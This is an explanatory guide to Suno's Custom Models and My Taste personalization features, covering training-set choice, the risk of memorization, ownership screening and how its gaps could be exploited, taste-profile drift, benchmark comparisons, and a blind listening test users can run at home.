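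In the worst case, the model copies a melody, riff or line of lyrics from an uploaded track into a supposedly new song. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that memorization in latent diffusion models, one family of audio models, grows as training sets shrink. Suno's design is different, but six tracks is a very small training set for any model. Producers will usually recognize their own hooks, but a collaborator using a shared model might not, so it helps to share the original tracks too.

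Stopping the training at the right moment can prevent some of this, but that moment is hard to find. *The Florence Price Art Song Dataset and Piano Accompaniment Generator* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on one composer's songs to write piano accompaniments in her style. The researchers saved a version after every ten passes through the training set and listened to each one accompany unfamiliar melodies. They preferred the version from 100 passes, and faults began to appear at 150. None of the five automatic measures they checked indicated that the 100-pass version was best.

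That model worked with notes rather than audio, so the numbers don't apply to Suno. But Suno can't have a person listen to every subscriber's model at ten different stages. It presumably stops training by an automatic rule, which will suit some sets of tracks better than others. If the model turns out badly, the user can only rebuild it with different tracks.

Mixed styles cause a different problem. Feld warns that if a user uploads polished masters together with rough demos, the model averages them. Averaging is more plausible for qualities that a style description rarely mentions, such as the brightness of the mix or the amount of reverb, than for tempo. A model trained on songs at 80 and 124 beats per minute would probably choose one of those tempos rather than settle on 102. Mixed uploads might produce a folk guitar over a weak dance beat, or a mix that is neither attractively rough nor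 properly finished. The style might also drift between the verse and the chorus.

### An experiment with three and six clips

There is still little research on personalizing music models with so few tracks. In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned three open music generators on tiny sets of recordings, producing 648 personalized models. Some were trained on three or six clips by one musician, each from a different track. Others were trained on clips that shared an instrument or a genre, or on a single melody.

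During training, every clip in a musician's set had the same caption, "a recording of [V] musician", with a rare, meaningless word in place of [V]. The researchers then used that word in new prompts, such as one for a rock song by the same musician. Because the word meant nothing to the original model, the model could only have learned to associate it with the musician through fine-tuning.

To test whether generated songs could be traced to their training clips, researchers mixed those clips with 228,000 unrelated ones. Software then ranked all the clips by similarity to each generated song. The score is the share of the song's training clips that appeared in the top ten. Random ranking would score about 0.00004.

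| What the clips had in common | Score with 3 clips | Score with 6 clips | Average clips found, out of 3 | Average clips found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0.473 | 0.374 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Musician | 0.352 | 0.214 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Genre | 0.101 | 0.041 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are the scores multiplied by the number of clips. Even three clips by a musician left a trace that software could find among hundreds of thousands of recordings. Yu and Liu suggest that scores fell with six clips because the models' output became more diverse. But part of the fall comes from how the score is calculated. A song that resembled exactly one of its training clips would score 0.33 in a set of three and 0.17 in a set of six. For musicians, the average number of clips found rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.3. So the songs may have depended less on any one clip while still resembling the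 set as a whole just as much.

The score also depended heavily on the generator, averaging 0.487 across all the sets for Stable Audio Open, 0.205 for Mustango and 0.140 for AudioLDM2. A Custom Model rebuilt on v6 might therefore stay either closer to the uploaded tracks or further from them than it did on v5.5.

A high score could mean that the model learned a musician's style or that it copied the clips, and this test can't distinguish between the two. All three generators use diffusion, whereas Suno chose autoregression. Nobody rated how the songs sounded, and the largest set had six clips, so the experiment doesn't show whether 12 or 24 would work better.

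### Six tracks in one style or twenty in three

A producer who has eight lo-fi hip-hop tracks, seven house tracks and five ambient ones, and wants to make more house, could upload their six best house tracks or all twenty tracks. Suppose Suno trains for 600 steps and uses one track per step. Suno hasn't published the real numbers, but the proportions would be the same for any fixed length of training.

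| | Six house tracks | All twenty tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per track | 100 | 30 |
| Steps spent on house | 600 | 210 |
| Steps spent on other genres | 0 | 390 |

With the larger set, 65% of the training goes to music the producer doesn't want, and there is only one more house track. The larger set should reduce copying, because each track is repeated less. If Suno attaches a good description to each track, a request for house might also draw mainly on the house tracks. But a user can't check that in advance, so the six house tracks are the safer choice, and adding the seventh is better if it is equally good.

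The producer can then build a second model from the eight hip-hop tracks. At the reported price, the two models cost 200 credits, and the third slot stays open for a rebuild. The ambient tracks are one short of the minimum.

If all twenty tracks were house, uploading most of them would make sense. Feld considers ten to fifteen consistent tracks more useful than thirty from three genres and several periods of production. Sonilo's caption for a picture of Suno's upload screen recommends 24 or more for the best results. These figures are compatible if the 24 tracks are consistent, but neither source supports its number with a comparison. Adding weak demos to a good set of ten just to reach a target would probably make the results worse.

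The tracks should be consistent but not identical. If all six are in A minor at 124 beats per minute, the model can't distinguish the key and tempo from the style. In a good set, the tracks share instruments and production but differ in melody, key and structure. A second mix of the same song adds very little. Yu and Liu similarly took each clip from a different track so that their models would learn a musician's recurring patterns and not memorize one song.

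Users also have to decide whether to include vocals. Feld states that Custom Models don't learn vocal identity, while Sonilo lists vocal tone among the things they learn. Suno's generator handles a song as one sound, so training on tracks that all have the same singer probably affects the voice. Users who plan to combine the model with a Voice might get cleaner results by training on instrumental versions, so that the model doesn't learn another singer's voice.

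### What users have heard

Reports from the v5.5 period are mostly favourable but subjective. Sonilo, which sells its own music service, built two models and judged 8 of 12 songs from one of them to be "on-brand". In a smaller trial, 3 of 4 songs seemed to belong with the original set.

Eight out of 12 is 67%, but even if everyone agreed on what counts as on-brand, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 86%. The person judging the songs also knew which model had made them and what it was supposed to sound like. A blind comparison would remove that problem.

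Feld describes a split among producers. Beatmakers and electronic musicians with a settled style tended to like the results, and noticed that their models had picked up details such as dry kick drums, reverb length or a fondness for half-time bridges. Songwriters and people who produce bands were less satisfied, finding that the models captured texture and arrangement but flattened the lyrics and vocal performance. Feld doesn't say how many people held either view, but the split is plausible because a repeated drum sound appears hundreds of times in six tracks, while a well-judged lyric may appear once.

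A claim that a Custom Model achieves a "90% style match" is useful only if it includes, at least, how the match was measured and how the ordinary model scored on the same requests. The figure could be one person's guess, the share of songs that a listener approved, or a similarity score from software. A software score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the style is present. Scores depend on the program, and unrelated songs in the same genre might score 0.85.

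### The ownership check

Suno requires subscribers to own the rights to every track they upload for a Custom Model. Making or performing a track doesn't always give them those rights. A co-writer may own part of the song, a label may own the recording, and a producer who leased a beat or used a sample may have permission to release the track but not to train a model on it. A subscriber is better off uploading six tracks they fully own than ten that require permission from three other people.

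The subscriber confirms ownership by ticking a box. According to Feld, Suno also screens each upload for copyrighted material. Suno announced in *Ensuring Content Integrity* that it had built content identification from Audible Magic into its upload process. Systems of this kind reduce a recording to a fingerprint and look for a match in a database of known recordings. A match suggests that the track is already registered, perhaps by the person uploading it. If there is no match, the track may be original or simply missing from the database.

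The screening makes mistakes in both directions. Jack Righteous (2026) collected complaints from users after Suno blocked their uploads, including home keyboard recordings and rough demos they believed they owned, for matching an existing work. As of June, no official fix worked for everyone. Feld suggests uploading an instrumental or another take of the same song. A musician with exactly six tracks can't train a model if one is wrongly rejected.

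By contrast, We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno's copyright safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which Terrence O'Brien of The Verge got slightly altered versions of famous songs past the copyright checks on uploads to Suno Studio. Suno may screen uploads for Custom Models differently, but it hasn't said that it does.

The live phrase test for Voices is much stricter than the tick required for custom models, and Feld sees no obvious reason for the difference. One possible reason is that Suno can test a person's voice on the spot, while nothing in a recording shows who owns it. Suno could still ask for more than a tick, for instance by having artists log in to the distribution account they used to release the tracks. That wouldn't work for unreleased music, and separate stems would be weak evidence of ownership, because anyone can now extract them from a finished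 song.

The gap may also weaken the protection that Voices offers. If a Custom Model picks up some of a singer's sound, a person could partly reproduce that singer's voice without taking the live test. Suno hasn't said whether it removes vocal identity from the tracks before training.

### Could someone copy another artist's catalogue?

Feld's main criticism is that six tracks is about the length of an EP, so someone could upload an independent artist's EP or a leaked album and, if the screening missed it, get a private model that imitates that artist. Screening is especially likely to miss unreleased tracks and DJ edits, because they often aren't in any rights database. The artist would have no realistic way to find out, since Suno publishes no record of uploads and has no system for notifying affected artists.

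Suno responds to such concerns by pointing to its general safeguards. Suno's *Safety Center* states that AI should enable originality, not imitation, and refers to training strategies called "Original Creation, By Design" that reduce the risk of unauthorized reproductions. According to AI Musicpreneur (2026), Brody said that Suno uses technology from Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud to prevent misuse, and that it was developing its own fingerprinting and watermarking. Roo Knows adds that Suno blocks requests for music that sounds exactly like a named living artist, and that Musixmatch's software compares both requests and finished songs with existing compositions.

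These measures are better at catching copied songs than copied styles. A person with a Custom Model doesn't need to name the artist, so a filter on requests won't block them. A new melody in the artist's style wouldn't match an existing composition. The training strategies may make the base model less likely to reproduce recordings, but fine-tuning then pushes it back toward six particular recordings, and Suno hasn't explained whether the same strategies apply at that stage. The upload screening is therefore the most important safeguard here, but it covers the little-known artists Feld is worried about least well.

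In September, Roo Knows argued that the ban on sharing prevented the obvious abuse of training a model on someone else's catalogue and passing it around. Suno lifted the ban five weeks later. Bands and production teams have a legitimate use for sharing, and the limit of ten people per model keeps a model from spreading widely within Suno. But a Premier subscriber with three models can now invite 30 people in total, and Suno has not announced any extra check on the tracks used to train a model before its owner shares it.

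## Using and correcting My Taste

Unlike a Custom Model, which learns from tracks the user picks, My Taste learns from the user's ordinary activity on Suno. This may include a joke song for a colleague or a week of jingles for a client. Suno then uses what My Taste has learned to expand short style descriptions.

### From a few words to a full description

According to Suno's *My Taste*, the feature works like this:

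1. On the Create page, type a few styles into the Style field.
2. Press the Magic Wand at the top right of the field.
3. Read the longer description that appears, and change or delete anything that doesn't fit.
4. Press Create.

A poor profile does limited damage because the user can see everything it adds before spending any credits. If the Magic Wand turns "slow love song" into a country ballad, the user can delete "country".

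ToolWorthy's review of v5.5 claims that My Taste also changes Suno's recommendations and its default settings for new songs. Suno promises "a more personalized experience", so it may use the profile elsewhere, but it has documented only the effect on the text. A user who writes the Style field by hand probably gets the same songs with My Taste on or off.

### Viewing, editing and turning it off

My Taste is on by default, and Suno has not announced any change to it since launch. To view, edit or disable it, the user clicks their avatar and chooses My Taste from the menu. (Suno's help page calls the menu item "My Test", probably a typo.) According to the same page, a setting called Style Augmentation must be on for the Magic Wand to reflect the user's habits, so it is worth checking if the descriptions seem impersonal.

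Users can manually curate their preference profile, and probably could when v5.5 came out, though ToolWorthy lists as a drawback that they "cannot manually curate or reset" it. *Personalization Profile Creation*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes Suno's privacy notice as promising that users can view, edit and disable such profiles. That version of the notice dates from 26 March 2026, the day Suno released v5.5. The next revision, in June, only added representatives for Europe and the UK (ConductAtlas, 2026), and ConductAtlas found it still in place on 21 October.

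The reviewer may be right about resetting, since Suno doesn't mention a button that clears the profile. It also hasn't said whether disabling My Taste deletes the profile, stops it from updating or only stops the Magic Wand from using it. Users may want to save a copy of the profile before disabling My Taste.

### How plays and requests could become a profile

Suno is vague about what data My Taste uses. In March it gave a person's most-used genres as an example, and its help page mentions listening and creation habits. ToolWorthy also lists liked songs, but doesn't cite a source.

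The example below is an illustration with invented numbers, because Suno has not published its method. Suppose the software gives 1 point for each play, 3 for each like and 5 for each request that names a genre, on the theory that typing a genre shows more interest than letting a song play:

score = plays + 3 × likes + 5 × requests

| Genre | Plays | Likes | Requests | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
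| Indie folk | 20 | 5 | 7 | 70 | 70% |
| Synth-pop | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20% |
| Lo-fi hip-hop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

When a request doesn't name a genre, the software could add the one with the highest share. For example, a language model could expand "slow love song" to "slow indie folk love song, fingerpicked acoustic guitar, soft harmonies, wistful". The genre would come from the table, "wistful" could come from a similar count of moods, and the language model would add the guitar and harmonies because they are common in indie folk.

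Suno could also have a language model write the profile instead of counting. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, tried this with 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer. They chose 15 heavily played tracks from each person's history, spread across artists to keep one album from filling the list. Three language models turned the titles, play counts, genres and other details into short paragraphs about the person's taste. Each employee rated 12 paragraphs based on their own listening and five based on other people's, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7.

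People generally rated their own profiles higher. Whether the history covered 30 days or a year made little difference, but the choice of language model had a clear effect. Listeners with narrow tastes recognized themselves more easily than listeners with broad ones. If My Taste works similarly, it will probably suit someone who makes only house music better than someone who changes genre every week.

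### Projects that distort the profile

Suppose the indie folk fan in the example spends a weekend making songs for a child's birthday. They make 12 requests for children's music and play the results 20 times, without liking any. That adds 20 + 5 × 12 = 80 points. Children's music now has 80 of 180 points, or 44%, and indie folk falls to 39%. The next "slow love song" they request could have a ukulele and a singalong chorus.

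One remedy is to let old activity fade. If the user goes back to their normal habits and earns the original 100 points each month, children's music still has a 21% share after two months. If the software also halves all old points every month, that share drops to 10%. But fading would also weaken a real interest that the user hadn't pursued for a while. Suno has not said whether it reduces the weight of old activity.

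Client work is harder to filter out because it can go on for months. Someone who makes 40 versions of a supermarket jingle has to play them to choose one, and may dislike all of them. Plays are therefore probably a weaker sign of taste on Suno than on a streaming service, where playing a song at least suggests that the person wanted to hear it.

Streaming services have similar problems, though. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes three: people play music for a purpose such as sleeping or exercising, play it for others, and share accounts. One engineer found that sleep music made up more than 30% of his listening, and his weekly recommendations were full of sleepy piano. Spotify also found that people who used music this way relied less on its recommendations.

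One participant in the Deezer study complained that about 20% of the time, the profiles picked out genres they didn't care about because they had played one track or artist a lot. The profiles also left out genres this person loved but seldom streamed, mainly because the person didn't know how to find good tracks. My Taste could similarly miss a style that someone comes to Suno to make for the first time.

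Another listener's history included eight plays of "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". Google's Gemini wrote that this person seemed to use some music for relaxation or as background, and the listener rated the profile 7 out of 7. Meta's Llama presented calm soundscapes as one of the person's interests, and the listener rated that profile 4. The profiles differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it may help to separate what someone likes from what they use music for. In My Taste, the simplest way to do that is to remove the genre that belongs to the project.

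Before a big client project, a user could turn My Taste off, then check afterwards whether the profile has changed. If it has, turning the feature off doesn't stop Suno from updating it. A separate account would keep the client work out of the user's own history, but might require a second subscription.

### When suggestions reinforce themselves

My Taste could also learn from its own suggestions. Suppose the indie folk fan makes ten more requests that don't name a genre, and the Magic Wand adds "indie folk" to each. If the software counts the expanded text, indie folk gains 50 points and its share rises from 70% to 80%. If it counts only what the fan typed, the share stays at 70%. Suno hasn't said which text the software counts.

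YouTube Music has a well-documented loop of this kind. Its ranking software retrains continuously on the past four weeks of activity, so songs it has already shown have the best chance of being shown again. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways to counter this on the homepage. Each test ran for two weeks and affected millions of visitors a day. The table gives three of the results, compared with the unchanged homepage. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

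| What the researchers changed | Use of music new to the listener | Use of releases up to 7 days old | Use of the homepage overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave recent releases a higher score | No clear change | No clear change | −0.28% |
| Corrected for a song's position on the screen | +4.70% | −3.39% | No clear change |
| Raised songs the software was unsure about | No clear change | +3.30% | No clear change |

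The first change shows how such a system can undo a correction. YouTube Music showed recent releases much more often at first, but listeners didn't click on many of them, so other parts of the software began showing them less. The increase disappeared within days.

The second change addressed one cause of the loop, which is that songs at the top of the screen get more clicks partly because of their position. The researchers added a small network that learned this effect during training, then removed it when the software ranked songs for listeners. The least-shown fifth of items appeared 9.2% more often, and people listened to more music they hadn't played before, but new releases did worse.

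These percentages don't apply to Suno, because YouTube Music ranks existing songs while My Taste writes descriptions. Still, the comparison suggests that an edit to My Taste may not last if the user keeps the habits that shaped the old profile. It also suggests that Suno could fix this by counting the words users type and ignoring those the Magic Wand adds.

Feedback loops don't explain all narrowing. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of listening, based on real data from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They varied how often the simulated listeners followed recommendations, from never to always. In every case, each person's listening became more concentrated on a few artists over time, even when they ignored recommendations. Those who followed recommendations more often spread their listening more evenly.

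Some of this narrowing may come from the simulation's design. When listeners chose for themselves, 40% of their options were artists they already played often. Still, if a Suno user's songs have all started to sound alike, the cause may be that the user keeps asking for the same things, rather than My Taste.

### What Spotify lets listeners correct

Spotify offers more ways to deal with a misleading listening history than Suno has described. Spotify has let listeners exclude playlists from their taste profile since February 2023, and Vice (2025) reports that it extended this to single tracks on 1 October 2025. Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* explains that excluding something reduces the influence of past and future listens on recommendations.

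Spotify applied exclusions to past listens because someone who had played white noise every night for a year might otherwise wait months to notice a difference. When it launched the option to exclude a playlist, it ignored only plays from that playlist, so the same song played elsewhere still counted.

By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the button, and on average they were playing about 4% more recommended music than before. These people had chosen to use the button, and Spotify's article gives no comparison group for the 4%, so the button may not have caused all of the increase. Spotify reports that the button also increased listening to recommended music in a controlled test before the launch, but gives no figure.

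In March 2026, the month Suno launched My Taste, Spotify announced a profile that listeners can read and adjust in their own words. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* said the test version would start with paying subscribers in New Zealand. According to Spotify's *Taste Profile*, users type what they want to change into a box labelled "Tell us more". The changes affect only Home page recommendations, and the feature can't follow strict rules such as "never show".

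Suno's help page doesn't mention a way to exclude a single song or project. The nearest equivalent is to edit the resulting genre or mood out of the profile, but this doesn't remove the activity that put it there.

### Comparing the text with My Taste on and off

A profile can look accurate and still produce unhelpful descriptions. Sguerra and colleagues found only a weak link between how well people recognized themselves in a profile and how well it predicted other tracks they had played. It is therefore worth testing what My Taste adds, as well as reading the profile. The test needs no songs, so it shouldn't use any credits:

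1. Choose a short entry that leaves the genre open, such as "slow love song". In v6, set the Variety slider to 0, because it also changes style descriptions.
2. With My Taste on, press the Magic Wand and save the result. Restore the original entry and repeat until there are five descriptions.
3. Turn My Taste off and collect five more from the same entry.
4. Cross out the words from the original entry, then count how many descriptions in each set contain each remaining word.

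The Magic Wand may word the same entry differently each time, so one description from each setting isn't enough. Suppose "acoustic" appears in five of the ten descriptions. If My Taste made no difference, there would still be a 10% chance that at least four of those five came from the "on" set. With 20 such words to compare, about two would do this by luck alone. A word that appears every time with My Taste on and never with it off is much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening by luck is only 0.4%.

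Repeating the test with an entry far from the user's habits also helps. If the indie folk fan types "death metal" and the Magic Wand keeps adding acoustic guitar, the profile is overriding the request. If the Magic Wand adds acoustic guitar only to "slow love song", My Taste is working as intended by supplying a detail the user didn't specify.

If the two sets look alike, the account may have too little history, or Style Augmentation may be off. If an unwanted word keeps appearing, the user can edit the profile and repeat the "on" half of the test, once immediately and again after a few weeks of normal use. If the word disappears and later returns, Suno has probably learned it again from the user's activity.

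## Testing whether personalization improves the songs

Shulman's description of v5.5 as "our best and most expressive model yet" compares it with Suno's earlier models. Independent tests provide some evidence on that claim, but none seems to isolate the effect of Voices, Custom Models or My Taste. Users therefore have to test each feature themselves, by comparing songs made with it to songs made on the same model without it.

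### How people and software judge songs

The simplest method is to have listeners rate each song. In the *HeartMuLa* test, nine people rated 20 songs from each of five systems without knowing which system had made them. Suno v4.5 averaged 76.1 and HeartMuLa 69.9, apparently out of 100, so these listeners didn't find the open model quite "Suno-level". Ratings show the size of a gap, but two people who like a song equally may give it different scores.

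Blind comparisons avoid that problem because listeners choose between two songs made from the same prompt without knowing where either came from. *Music Arena*, which describes a public website for such comparisons, calls listening studies the gold standard but says they are expensive and hard to compare with one another.

Automatic scorers are cheaper. They are programs trained on people's ratings to predict a new song's score from its sound. SongEval and SongBench are two of the best known for full songs.

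### How v5.5 and v6 rank

The best evidence for "best" comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. It turns blind votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, listeners should prefer it in about this share of pairs:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* rated Suno v5.5 at 1171, v5 at 1137 and v4.5 at 1065. Under the Elo formula, listeners would choose v5.5 over v5 about 55% of the time and over v4.5 about 65% of the time. These percentages are approximate because the firm describes its scale only as Elo-like. Mureka V9, a competitor's model, was rated 1177, too close to v5.5 to tell which is better. So v5.5 was probably Suno's best model for instrumentals until v6, by a modest margin.

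On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for songs with vocals, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, v6 scored 1144 and v6-mini scored 1132 in early November. v5.5 was not listed. The two leaderboards use different music, voters and reference points, so the 1144 doesn't mean that v6 is worse than v5.5. The 12-point difference between v6 and v6-mini is within the margin of error, so a free user may be getting nearly the same quality as a subscriber in an ordinary song.

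*YuE2* (2026) describes an open song generator and compares it with five Suno models on 192 prompts. Each model made two songs per prompt, and software kept the one with the clearer lyrics. The table gives the average automatic scores for Suno's models.

| Suno model | SongBench | SongEval | Match with the request, out of 5 | Speech sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 6.70 | 4.37 | 4.41 | 5.8% |
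| v5 | 6.87 | 4.36 | 4.59 | 8.1% |
| v5.5 | 6.72 | 4.22 | 4.59 | 6.0% |
| v6 | 6.56 | 4.31 | 4.63 | 7.6% |
| v6-wild | 6.42 | 4.22 | 4.59 | 7.5% |

Both song scorers rated v5.5 below v5, and SongBench rated v6 below even v4.5. In a blind test, 62 experts with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research compared Suno's songs in pairs with YuE2's, which software had picked as the best of eight attempts. The experts preferred Suno v4.5 in 30.5% of judgments and YuE2 in 57.3%. They were almost evenly split between v5 and YuE2, at 39.9% to 40.4%, and preferred v6 to YuE2 by 59.3% to 31.6%. These results compare the Suno models only indirectly, through YuE2, but the gap between v4.5 and v6 is large and in the opposite direction to SongBench's.

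The experts also compared YuE2 with v5.5. On audio quality alone, they chose YuE2 more often, even when it had only two attempts per prompt.

The claim "most expressive" has less support. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) gives SongBench scores for 316 songs with vocals from each system, one per prompt. v5.5 scored 6.78 for singing, below v5's 7.04. SongBench's vocal score covers clarity, steady pitch and technique, which isn't quite the same as expressiveness. SongBench's scores for v6 were also badly wrong, so the lower score is weak evidence that v5.5's singing is worse.

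None of these results involves Voices, Custom Models or My Taste. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* lists standard settings for every model, and none of them is for personalization. The StepAudio comparison also used default settings. The closest thing to evidence about the features themselves is informal, such as Sonilo's small trial of its own Custom Models on v5.5.

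### Why an automatic score won't settle it

SongBench scores are a weak test of whether a personalized song is better than an ordinary one, because both songs come from Suno and scorers are much worse at comparing two songs from the same system.

*SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) built a scorer from 11,717 songs, including many by Suno v4, v4.5 and v5. At least three musically trained people rated each song from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, such as melody, mixing and vocals. On 352 songs from systems outside the training set, SongBench's musicality ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for SongEval was 0.59.

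They then tested whether each scorer could pick which of two songs experts preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The songs came from Suno and an open generator called LeVo. Wu and colleagues don't name the Suno version they used for this test.

| Songs in the pair | SongEval correct | SongBench correct |
|---|---|---|
| One by LeVo, one by Suno | 82.47% | 85.57% |
| Both by Suno | 55.10% | 62.24% |
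| Both by LeVo | 43.48% | 64.13% |

For pairs of Suno songs, the percentages correspond to 54 correct answers out of 98 for SongEval and 61 for SongBench. Guessing could easily produce SongEval's result. SongBench did better than guessing, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 71%.

Wu and colleagues blame a ceiling effect. SongEval's scores bunch near the top of its scale, so Suno v4.5, v4.5+ and v5 got almost identical scores of 4.45, 4.45 and 4.44. SongBench's scores for them were further apart, at 6.60, 6.79 and 6.86. But SongBench's low score for v6 suggests that a scorer trained on older Suno songs may not measure what listeners like about newer ones.

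*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a public competition. Teams built software to predict experts' ratings of AI-generated songs, including some by unspecified versions of Suno. Eighteen teams submitted valid entries for predicting overall musicality. The winner's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at about 0.70, but its accuracy at identifying the best songs was only 0.383 out of 1. The team that identified the best songs most accurately, at 0.410, came second to last overall. Ma and colleagues conclude that the software could rank songs broadly but often underrated the very good ones.

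A small calculation shows what this means for personalization. Suppose a Custom Model really does make the better song in 75% of pairs, and a scorer picks the better of two Suno songs 62% of the time. The scorer would favour the Custom Model in

0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 56% of pairs

That is about 11 out of 20, when a useless feature would get 10. The scorer would hide a large improvement almost completely.

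Scorers also don't account for what the user is trying to do. If a Voice reproduces an untrained singer's wobbly pitch, a lower vocal score could mean that the feature is working. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite research showing that scorers trained on SongEval's data use genre as a shortcut for quality and overrate pop. If a Custom Model moves songs from generic pop toward the user's own ambient style, their scores might fall even though the model is working as intended.

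### A test with 20 pairs

People can run a better test at home. It needs a helper to keep the order secret, and it works like this:

1. Write 20 prompts, each with lyrics and a style description, of the kind the user normally makes. Finish all 20 before generating anything.
2. Generate each prompt once with the feature and once without it. Keep the base model, lyrics and sliders the same.
3. The helper flips a coin to choose one of the two songs from each generation, without listening first.
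4. The helper matches the loudness of the two chosen songs, then flips a coin to decide which one to play first.
5. The listener hears both without seeing titles or cover images and chooses one. Ties aren't allowed.
6. After all 20 pairs, the helper reveals which songs used the feature and counts the choices.

The 40 generations cost 400 credits, or 16% of Pro's monthly allowance.

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) used a similar design to test whether further training had improved a music model, which is much like testing a Custom Model. For each of 40 descriptions, the researchers generated one 30-second clip from the model before that training and one from the model after it, then played them to listeners in random order. Both clips started from the same random seed, which removes some of the chance variation between them. A Suno user may not be able to reuse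 a seed, so the variation has to average out over the 20 pairs.

People may prefer a song simply because it is louder, so a Custom Model trained on quiet masters might lose a comparison for that reason alone. Artificial Analysis adjusts every track toward an average loudness of −16 LUFS by turning the whole track up or down without compressing it. Many audio editors can do the same.

Matching the volume this way requires downloading all 40 songs, which would use two months of a Pro subscriber's allowance. Premier's monthly allowance of 60 downloads is enough. On Pro, the helper can instead play the songs directly from Suno and adjust the volume until both choruses give the same reading on a phone's sound meter. This is less precise but uses no downloads.

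Listening to 40 songs of three and a half minutes each takes 2 hours 20 minutes, while playing only the first verse and chorus of each, about 90 seconds, takes an hour. Much shorter excerpts are risky because a Voice that sounds right in a quiet verse may sound wrong in the chorus. *Is One Score Enough?* (Lv, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that singing quality varies over a song and that listeners pay particular attention to highlights and obvious mistakes.

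The helper can also repeat four of the pairs at the end in reverse order, without counting them in the total. A listener who changes their mind about most of the repeated pairs probably can't hear a consistent difference. The experts who judged YuE2 had similar hidden checks, and their answers counted only if they passed at least four out of five in each batch.

### The right question for each feature

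"Which song is better?" isn't always what the user wants to know.

| Feature | Question for the listener | Song to compare it with | Best listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Which one sounds more like the singer? | Same prompt, no Voice | Someone who knows the singer's voice |
| Custom Model | Which one fits better with the catalogue? | Same prompt on ordinary v6 | Someone who knows the catalogue |
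| My Taste | Which one do you prefer? | Same short entry, expanded with My Taste off | The user |

For Voices, the helper can play a real recording of the singer before each pair, preferably not the one used to create the Voice. If the singer is a baritone and half of the ordinary songs have a female vocal, the Voice will win those pairs even if it is a poor likeness. Setting Vocal Gender the same way for both songs, where the option is available, makes the test harder and more useful. If the Voice loses, the table of symptoms in the section on recording a voice may help identify the cause.

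A good likeness doesn't guarantee a good song, so it makes sense to also ask listeners which version they prefer. Scores of 18 out of 20 for likeness and 6 out of 20 for preference would mean that the Voice is recognizable but people would rather hear the synthetic singer. That may be acceptable for a personal demo but a problem for a release.

For a Custom Model, the best reference tracks are ones the user left out of the training set. The ordinary songs should have a carefully written style description, because the feature is worth 100 credits only if it does better than good instructions. A model that copies riffs from the uploaded tracks would also fit the catalogue extremely well, so a high score should prompt a check for the signs of overfitting.

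My Taste is the only feature for which friends' opinions are of little use, because it is meant to suit one person. The test should start with the free comparison of descriptions with My Taste on and off. If the two sets look alike, there is no reason to spend 400 credits on the songs. For the songs, the helper should press the Magic Wand and hide the expanded descriptions from the user, because a user who reads "wistful indie folk" will know which song to expect.

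### How to read the result

If the feature made no difference, each choice would be like a coin toss. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 tosses, and 21,700 of them have 15 or more heads. A useless feature would therefore be chosen at least 15 times in about 2% of tests. A result of 14 is weaker evidence, because 14 or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

The test can easily miss a small improvement. The table shows how often a feature would reach 15, depending on how often the listener would choose its songs in the long run.

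| Long-run preference for the feature | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (no difference) | 2% |
| 55% | 6% |
| 65% | 25% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 85% | 93% |

An advantage as small as v5.5's over v5 on instrumentals, a win rate of around 55%, would nearly always go unnoticed. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 800 pairs and 16,000 credits, more than a Pro subscription provides in six months. An improvement that small isn't worth pursuing for most users.

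A score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run preference anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so it doesn't prove that the feature does nothing. Modrzejewski and colleagues likewise point out that failing to find a difference between two systems in a published test doesn't establish that they are equal.

Adding listeners helps less than it seems to. Five friends who judge the same 20 pairs give 100 answers, but one unlucky generation affects five of those answers. Counting each person's choices separately is better. If one friend chooses the song made with the feature 16 times and another chooses it 7 times, their tastes may differ.

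The result applies only to the Voice or Custom Model tested. A producer whose techno model wins 17 out of 20 comparisons has learned little about how a folk model would do.

### How an unfair comparison can fool the user

People who have just built a Custom Model tend to experiment with it. Suppose a producer makes eight songs with the new model and two without it, then compares the best song from each group. If the feature has no effect, each of the ten songs is equally likely to be the best, so the Custom Model has an 80% chance of having produced the better of the two. The producer would hear a real difference between those two songs, but it would come from the extra attempts.

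*YuE2* reports that its system averaged 6.73 on SongBench with two attempts per prompt and 6.96 with eight. That gain of 0.23 required no change to the model and is larger than the 0.17 between Suno v4.5 and v5 in the same test. Part of the gain is circular, because the software chose among the eight attempts mainly by SongBench's own musicality score. Audio quality, which wasn't a factor in the choice, hardly changed on a separate automatic measure, and the lyric error rate rose from 8.4% to 9.8%.

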